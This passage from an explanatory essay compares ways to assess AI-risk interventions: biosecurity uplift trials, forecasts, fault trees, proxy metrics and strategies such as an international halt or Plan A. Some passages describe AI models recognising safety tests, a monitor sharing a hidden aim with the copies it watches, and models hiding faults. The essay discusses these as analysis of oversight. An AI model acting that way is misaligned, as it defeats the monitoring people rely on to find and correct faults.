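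The "fifth" is a guess, and the trial's results can't make it more accurate. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't change how many people try. If a helpful model encouraged twice as many novices to attempt an attack, that could matter more than anything the trial measured. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

In lessons published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers stressed that the trial directly tested only one threat model. A study of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder to run. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it ran.

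#### Would 2026 models do better?

The result is already out of date. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND have since reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what they found about one of the tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials for the task but only 12 of them finished it, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

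Many of the 56 people requested both the right materials and several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked. Counting only those 29, the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Much of the failure came from choices that the models should have been able to help with. Mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models don't make, and handled badly written questions less well.

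This is a good reason to expect a larger effect from newer models, but it does not show how much larger. The participants who chose the right materials may also have been better in the laboratory, in which case 41% is too high for the other participants. Measuring the effect would require another trial with current models, and nobody seems to have published one.

#### Compared with what?

The comparison group determines what a trial measures. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) asked non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used a model from the start, one used only a search engine, and one started with the search engine and later revised its plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.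 This design measures the model's help in creating a plan separately from its help in improving one.

In all four fields, the model's instructions were sometimes as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a substantial improvement over the search engine only for radiological weapons. A company that had looked only at the quality of the model's answers would have overestimated the harm the model added.

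If attackers can already download a capable model, a new model should be compared with that one, not with a search engine. The developer Reflection therefore gave the comparison group Kimi K3, an existing model, when it tested whether its Beam model would help novices plan to reconstruct a virus. This was the right comparison for a decision about release, although according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* the trial was small, involved no laboratory work and did not produce a statistically significant result.

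### Comparisons after a rule changes

Governments rarely choose at random who has to obey a law, so researchers can compare companies, countries or periods that a rule affected with others that it didn't. Enders and Sandler's study of airport metal detectors worked well because the rule changed on a clear date and there were enough incidents to see a pattern. If they had counted only hijackings, they would have missed the other kinds of attack that replaced hijackings.

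The closest example in AI is the fall in Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore after Malaysia began requiring export permits. Those imports might have fallen anyway, for example if Chinese firms had switched to renting. One could compare them with imports from a country that had not changed its rules. However, if smugglers moved to that country, its exports would rise as Malaysia's fell. The comparison would then count the same chips twice and overstate the rule's effect, and the error would be largest when smugglers could most easily avoid the rule.

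The new American policy on synthetic DNA will offer a better opportunity. Suppose researchers send realistic dangerous orders to two groups of suppliers, before and after the policy takes full effect in October 2027:

| Suppliers | Orders filled before | Orders filled after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified under the policy | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Not certified | 70% | 55% | −15 points |

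The usual method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the uncertified suppliers' 15-point improvement from the certified suppliers' 40-point improvement, which gives an estimated policy effect of 25 points. It assumes that without the policy, both groups would have improved by 15 points. If the uncertified suppliers improved only because they were copying the certified ones, the true effect on certified suppliers is 40 points. If the suppliers that sought certification were already planning to improve, the true effect is less than 25 points. Even a perfect estimate would not show how many real attackers went to an uncertified supplier instead.

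A fair comparison is even harder to find for frontier AI laws. There are only a few developers, and they sell the same models nearly everywhere. If California's law makes OpenAI safer, customers in Texas benefit too, so we can't use Texas to see what would have happened without the law. Comparing OpenAI in 2025 with OpenAI in 2027 doesn't isolate the law's effect either, because its models will have changed a great deal.

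A law can also change what people record. Suppose AI companies have 100 serious incidents a year and report 20% of them. If a new law cuts incidents to 50 and raises the reporting rate to 80%, reported incidents double from 20 to 40, although the real number has halved.

There seems to be no published comparison that shows how much a frontier AI law has reduced the risk of catastrophe. Such a comparison would have to rely on something easier to count, such as stolen models or agents escaping from tests.

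### Asking experts

When there are no outcomes to count, researchers can ask experts. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts about 27 measures from earlier research. The experts came from several fields, including AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. They considered a broad range of the measures both effective and feasible, and stressed outside scrutiny, testing in advance, and transparency.

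That was a useful start, but "effective" can mean reducing risk by 5% or by 50%. Knowing that most of the options would help is of little use to a government that has time to pass only one law.

Later studies asked for probabilities. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The study also asked about the risk under various safeguards. Asking the same person for the risk with and without a safeguard is the most direct way to estimate its effect.

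The wording of a forecasting question can affect the answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks Congress will require DNA screening only after a terrorist group has nearly succeeded in an attack. The forecaster may estimate a higher risk in a world with the law than in one without it, even though the law helps. One solution is to ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether Congress passes the law.

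#### How good are the experts?

The trial with 153 novices provided a check on some forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) what share of each group in the trial would finish the core tasks.

| | Without AI | With AI |
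|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions even though they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so the result could partly be chance.

The forecasters disagreed much more about the risk of a catastrophe. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. If a measure halved the risk, the higher group would think it prevented at least 200 times as much harm as the lower group would.

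Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, perhaps because good evidence helps people agree. But people also tend to move towards a group's opinion when they see it, whether or not the group is right.

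The forecasters also estimated how the result of a future trial would change their view of the risk. If 25% of novices with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 5% without it, their median estimate of the annual risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. By these estimates, a fivefold increase in laboratory success only about doubles the risk, presumably because novices are only one source of it. A safeguard that kept novices with AI at the lower success rate would reduce the annual risk by about 0.4 percentage points.

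Such a figure connects an experiment on one step to the risk of catastrophe, which no trial can do alone, but it is still an opinion. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave lower estimates of the risk than the others, 0.18% at first and 0.10% later. That is some reason to prefer lower numbers, but people who correctly predict how students perform in a laboratory may still be wrong about terrorists. Nobody can check the forecasts of a catastrophe in the same way, because nearly all the forecasters expect a year without an outbreak.

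### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A quantitative risk model breaks a catastrophe into parts, gives each part a probability and combines these into an overall probability. If people disagree about the result, they can see which part they disagree about. Nuclear regulators have used such models for decades, but as Karnofsky notes, those models cover a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core. AI could cause harm in many more ways.

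*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts for AI. It models nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, each attempt's chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it. Multiplying the four numbers gives the expected damage per year. If 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $10 million, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of the four numbers by just 20%, the expected damage roughly doubles.

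To estimate the effect of AI on one of the nine attacks, nine cybersecurity experts judged how each number would change if models could solve harder problems on two hacking benchmarks. They discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, a method known as a Delphi study. AI models playing the role of experts gave the estimates for the other eight attacks. A computer then drew random values from all the estimated ranges many times to get a range for the total.

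In seven of the nine cases, the AI models available at the time increased the expected damage. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. They also disagreed more when the benchmark problems were harder, so the estimates are least certain for the more capable models that people worry about most. The simulated experts generally predicted less harm than the human experts and were more confident in their predictions. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

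Their models also measure economic damage, most of which could come from ordinary crime. Models of loss of control are less developed because there are no records of past cases. Barrett and Baum's diagram and Carlsmith's six probabilities are still useful examples, but the numbers in such models are mostly one person's judgement.

#### A small fault tree with ranges

A fault tree combines the earlier calculations for necessary steps and for alternative routes. The following example uses invented numbers for an AI-assisted biological attack over ten years. For the attack to become a catastrophe, all of these must happen:

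- A group makes a serious attempt (5% to 50%, with a middle value of 20%).
- It gets a capable model, either by downloading an open-weight one (40% to 80%, middle 60%) or in some other way, such as theft or getting round a closed model's safeguards (10% to 70%, middle 30%).
- It gets the materials (20% to 60%, middle 40%).
- It makes and releases the pathogen, and the outbreak outruns the response (5% to 20%, middle 10%).

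With the middle values, the chance of getting a model is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%. The probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.72 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58%. It ranges from 0.02% with all the lowest values to 5.6% with all the highest.

If developers withhold dangerous weights, the chance that the group can download a suitable model falls by two-thirds. If governments require DNA screening, the chance that it gets the materials falls by 25% to 45%, with a middle value of 35%. At the middle values, the two interventions reduce risk by nearly the same amount, 0.22 percentage points for withholding weights and 0.20 for screening. The table shows how the results change when one input moves to the low or high end of its range and the others stay at their middle values.

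| Input that changes | Removed by withholding weights (low end / high end) | Removed by screening (low end / high end) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt | 0.06 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.50 |
| Open-weight model available | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.24 |
| Model obtained in another way | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Materials obtained | 0.11 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.30 |
| Outbreak outruns the response | 0.11 / 0.45 | 0.10 / 0.40 |
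| Effect of screening | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The chance of a serious attempt changes the size of the risk more than any other input, but it doesn't affect which of the two interventions is better, because it multiplies both results by the same amount. Choosing between them therefore doesn't require settling disagreements about terrorists' motives.

The ranking depends most on the chance that the group can get a capable model some other way. If that chance is 10%, withholding weights removes more than 1.5 times as much risk as screening. If it is 70%, withholding weights removes less than half as much risk as screening, because the group can usually get a model anyway. The two interventions remove the same amount of risk when the chance is about 35% and the other inputs are at their middle values.

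If a computer draws every input at random from its range, with all values equally likely, withholding weights is the better option in about two draws in five. If a study then showed that the chance of getting a model in another way was below 20%, withholding would be better in nearly every draw, and if the chance was above 50%, in almost none. Someone choosing between the two should therefore spend the research budget on testing closed models' safeguards and security against theft.

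#### When one event affects another

The fault tree leaves out any effect that withholding weights has on how hard people try to steal them. A Bayesian network can include it. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. The earlier example of a race that makes both companies and governments more careless is a very small Bayesian network.

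Suppose that when developers withhold weights, the chance of getting a model another way rises from 30% to 45%. Withholding then lowers the risk by only 0.13 percentage points instead of 0.22, and screening is clearly better. RAND models the same kind of reaction in users who switch between monitored and unmonitored AI.

Adding arrows makes a model more realistic, but somebody has to estimate the numbers for each one. Calculation also can't reveal a route to catastrophe that the modellers left out. This example omits attackers who need no AI and attackers who take a live pathogen from a laboratory.

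### When the proxy improves and the risk does not

People can't measure the risk of catastrophe directly, so they rely on proxies, such as test scores, refusal rates and the number of companies with published safety policies. A proxy is useful only as long as it changes when the risk does.

Benchmark scores can be a poor measure of risk if they test the wrong part of the job. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, leading experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI 28%, and recent models alone 55% to 61%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on computer-based biology tasks. In the laboratory, the benefit was too small to detect, far below what one would have expected from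 the test scores.

The same gap can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If filtering the training data halves a model's virology score but an attacker can still paste the missing facts into the prompt, the risk may have fallen very little.

A proxy also becomes less reliable when people try to raise the score directly. If a regulator judges companies by how often their models refuse a published list of dangerous requests, a company can train its model on requests that resemble the list. Its score could reach 100% while the model still answers the same requests when they are reworded. This can happen even if the company is honest, because its engineers may simply fix the failures they can see.

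The number of published policies is an even weaker proxy, because it doesn't reflect what the policies contain. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the number of companies with a safety policy did not change. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so the number could rise even if each company promises less. Test reports have a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues mention a review that checked companies' reports on chemical and biological tests against a common standard and found that none fully met it.

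Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, defended vague early policies, arguing that companies could try them, notice problems and improve them. He suggested judging companies partly by how often they revise their policies. But a company can revise a policy to make it weaker, as Anthropic's change shows, so the number of revisions is not a good measure either. Particular decisions would be a better measure, such as whether a company delayed a model after a bad test result when it would otherwise have released it.

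Researchers can also check a cheap proxy, such as a benchmark, against a measure closer to real harm. The organiser whose lessons METR published proposes running large trials about twice a year. Companies would keep using benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would test whether higher scores still meant that novices could do more in a laboratory. If a trial found a dangerous effect, companies could tighten the safeguards on models they had already released. This would not work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

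## Choosing a combination of interventions

Choosing the interventions that each remove the most risk on their own could produce the wrong set, even if those amounts were known exactly. Suppose a catastrophe could happen in 100 equally likely ways, 50 through misuse and 50 through loss of control. Slower training would prevent 30 of each. DNA screening and similar defences would prevent 45 of the misuse cases, and tighter control of models inside companies would prevent 45 of the loss-of-control cases. Slower training is the best single choice because it would prevent 60 cases. But if a government can adopt only two interventions, the other two would together prevent 90. Slower training combined with either of them would prevent 75, assuming the other intervention would already prevent all 30 of the cases that slower training prevents in its category.

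### Safeguards that fail together

Two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous cases will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent. But if each still misses 10% and a common cause defeats both in 5% of cases, together they will miss about 5.3%, more than five times as many. That total is the 5% due to the common cause plus about 0.3% in which both fail independently.

A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the rate could not fall below 5%. A much worse safeguard that misses 30% of cases for unrelated reasons would cut the rate to 1.6%. People choosing an additional safeguard should therefore ask what single event would defeat both it and the existing ones.

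An AI company often supplies both a test and the data that outsiders use to check that test. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on Anthropic's own capability index, so a mistake in the index could have misled both organisations. A company has a similar problem when it uses one copy of a model to monitor other copies. A trick that works on the monitored copies may also work on the monitor, and if training has given the model a hidden aim, the monitor has it too.

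One remedy is to have independently trained AIs monitor one another, which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) adds that the monitors should come from other companies and countries, and that people should review anything suspicious. This should help, but models trained on much the same text, or on one another's answers, may still share some blind spots.

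Several interventions can also fail together because training an AI system to a given ability takes less computation over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. This decline weakens export controls, training thresholds and inspections of large data centres together, but it does not weaken vaccines or software repairs.

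### Interventions that help or hinder one another

A limit on AI research could be effective if combined with records of where AI chips are. The records alone would not slow anyone down, but the limit is hard to enforce without them. Alexander reports an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, most of them because they are in enormous data centres and the rest through sales records. Inspectors could then check what those chips were doing. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, provided that hidden chips stay rare and algorithms do not improve too suddenly.

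People can start building this capacity before they agree on how to use it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists technical measures common to several very different plans, such as an emergency halt and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects.

Other interventions conflict. Secrecy makes a model harder to steal, but it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports Kokotajlo's solution, which is for companies to publish "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then see which values a company was training into its models and whether it was using dangerous practices. But published training methods could help others build models of their own.

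One critic of the proposal wanted to restrict publication because someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Someone replying on behalf of the AI Futures Project said such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could secretly run it. Fist and colleagues instead want companies to share most of the science of AI progress voluntarily, and want the law to require publication only of information about risk, such as incidents. They would allow companies to keep secret some breakthroughs that foreign competitors lack.

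Licensing has a similar drawback. It could stop a reckless developer, but it could also protect a few large companies from competitors or let officials reward their friends. Licensing might therefore reduce the risk of losing control of a model while increasing the risk that a small group uses one to seize power.

### Five strategies

#### An international halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, assume that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Their proposed agreement, led by the US and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The agreement would let people keep using existing models.

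The agreement would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take five years to do 10^24 operations, so a hidden cluster of that size could not easily break the ban. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, because that research would steadily weaken the limit.

MIRI says the world has to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Its best argument is that once such a model exists, governments would have to control everyone who might run it, as well as everyone who might train another.

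But a halt that lasts decades would have to survive many changes of government. Alexander notes that New START, a nuclear treaty between the US and Russia, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might fail. But they argue that leaders should prepare for a long halt, which they can always shorten, because nobody knows how long the safety problem will take to solve. Some people fear the surveillance a halt would involve. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence.

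#### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how the US and China could delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. "Plan A", as the group calls it, has four principles:

- ban very fast progress driven by automated AI research;
- make frontier research public;
- let several companies in several countries reach similar levels;
- make progress reversible if the deal breaks down.

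Developers would keep improving AI until it matched top human experts in the mid-2030s, then pause and use it for safety research. Each country could destroy the data centres its rival had built since the deal, either by remote switch or because they were in third countries (the US might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada). Without this safeguard, both sides would have far more chips for a renewed race if the deal broke down.

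Defenders of Plan A prefer it to a complete halt because they argue that a deal is more likely to last if both sides keep benefiting from it, and that expert-level AI could do far more safety research than people could. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts the second claim. He predicts in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that people working with AIs on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers and then press on. The plan's defenders reply that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

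They give the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. They don't claim it is safe, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan is carried out. He prefers it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

#### Low-regret preparation

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, who are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, look for policies that:

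1. apply only to AI development that could cause serious, irreversible harm;
2. don't slow the spread of existing AI, and preferably speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears;
4. don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations on transparency, government expertise, risk management, verification technology, resilience, the US lead over China and diplomacy. People who disagree about the future can support many of these recommendations. Fist and colleagues also worry that if governments don't prepare, a public backlash could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on data centres.

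Policies that have few downsides even if AI is not dangerous may be far too weak if it is. Zvi raises this problem with a similar approach proposed by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who wants to invest in security and pandemic defences. Zvi thinks these are worth having but would not be enough against superintelligence. The institute's answer is that preparation makes stronger action possible and is necessary for the form of pacing it prefers.

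Buterin would go further and have both sides agree in advance on events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Zvi likes the idea but asks who could make such a promise credible, since people have ignored supposed red lines before.

#### Resilience first

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that if they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. They would intervene mainly outside the AI companies, with better software security, DNA screening and controls on dangerous materials.

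*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that keeping dangerous AI scarce is a brittle strategy because it depends on one chokepoint. A single discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. The paper also points to programs that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These programs were free to everyone and became important tools for defenders.

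MIRI's researchers object that some weapons, especially biological ones, may be much easier to make than to defend against. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that society can make each of these harder to obtain. They admit that the US government is bad at the patient coordination this takes, but they would rather improve that coordination than rely on emergency powers.

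That reply does not cover loss of control. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the view in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. Outside defences will not be enough if superintelligence is possible soon, but a worldwide halt would be a very expensive mistake if it isn't.

#### No brakes

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the US should develop AI as fast as possible while denying China chips, manufacturing tools, software and expertise. Dodge and Hochberg assume that China would break any agreement and that inspectors could not catch it because the same AI can serve civilian and military purposes. They think a treaty would mainly restrain the US, because its courts would enforce it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles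 and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

This is a serious warning against any deal that relies on trust, but it is less convincing against inspections of training runs. A run that exceeds a limit on computation breaks the rule whatever the model is for, and large data centres are hard to hide.

Kokotajlo raises the bigger problem that AI could be far more dangerous to its owner than nuclear weapons are. Winning the race does not help if nobody can control the winning model. Dodge and Hochberg's closest reply is that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, but that works only if people can control the better one. Maxwell Tabarrok, who also opposes slowing down, answers more directly that companies have a commercial reason to make AI controllable, because customers want AI that does what they ask, and that safety has improved along with capability so far. He asks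 what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos safe. His argument is weakest for a model that hides its faults, because customers can't press companies to fix faults they don't notice.

### Comparing the intervention points

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four strategies by how much risk each leaves. It rates the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low under a halt, and the risk of permanent bad government as medium. It rates all of these risks except misuse as high under a US race for dominance. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they work for MIRI, which favours a halt.

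The table below also gives judgements, but about intervention points instead of whole strategies. It assumes that people carry out the interventions competently over the next few years, that AI is substantially speeding up AI research, that alignment is hard, and that the US leads by about half a year.

| Intervention point | Misuse | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
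| Chips and computing capacity | **Partial:** delays new models, but not those people already have | **Partial:** a longer lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety | **Partial:** records can expose a secret project, but whoever allocates chips gains power | **Partial:** records could make a deal verifiable, but export bans alone don't end the race |
| Training choices | **Partial:** filtering removes knowledge that attackers may be able to supply | **Partial:** better rewards fix measurable faults, not hidden ones | **Little:** owners can train a model to obey only them | **Little:** competitors can choose differently |
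| Pace of AI research | **Partial:** gives defenders time, but existing models remain | **Strong:** gives people time to find faults before AI does most of the research | **Partial:** makes it harder for one group to get far ahead | **Partial:** a joint limit helps, but one side's pause may not |
| Safety tests | **Partial:** developers often repair the weak safeguards that tests find | **Partial:** models may recognise the tests | **Little:** an obedient model can pass, and its owners may choose the tests | **Little:** one company's results don't restrain another |
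| Release and security of weights | **Partial:** delays amateurs by months, but capable states by less | **Partial:** keeps copies where the developer can stop them, but internal use continues | **Little:** leaves the model with the people who already control it | **Partial:** makes it harder to steal a rival's lead |
| Defences outside AI companies | **Strong:** work whichever model the attacker uses | **Partial:** may slow an early escape, but not a far more capable system | **Little:** the group may control the defences | **Little:** reduce some damage, but not the reasons to race |
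| Legal powers to inspect and halt | **Partial:** can stop a service, but not downloaded copies | **Partial:** can stop an early failure if someone notices it | **Partial:** courts and whistleblowers can resist, but officials may be involved | **Partial:** bind domestic competitors, but not foreign ones |

The two strong entries are in different rows and columns, and no row has a strong effect on seizure of power. A government worried about that risk would have to combine several partial measures, and should check that the same few officials don't control all of them.

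If AI speeds up AI research only slightly, the rating for slowing research as a protection against loss of control drops from strong to partial, because there is less acceleration to prevent. The rating for legal powers rises from partial to strong, because legislators have time to pass laws and correct them before models become much more dangerous. Slight acceleration is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and it also makes a low-regret approach look better.

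If alignment is easy, training choices protect strongly against loss of control, and slowing research does little to reduce that risk. The interventions do not become more effective against seizure of power, because a model that reliably does what its owner wants is a better tool for a coup. Those rated partial against seizure of power would therefore deserve more of the effort.

If rivals are only weeks behind, withholding a model has little effect on misuse, because someone else will soon offer the same abilities. Slower research by one country also drops to a partial rating against loss of control. But chip records could rise to a strong rating against rivalry, because they would let each side check that the other was keeping to an agreement. A close race could make such an agreement easier to reach, since one of the critics Zvi quotes thinks China might accept equality with the US but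 not a deal that keeps it behind.
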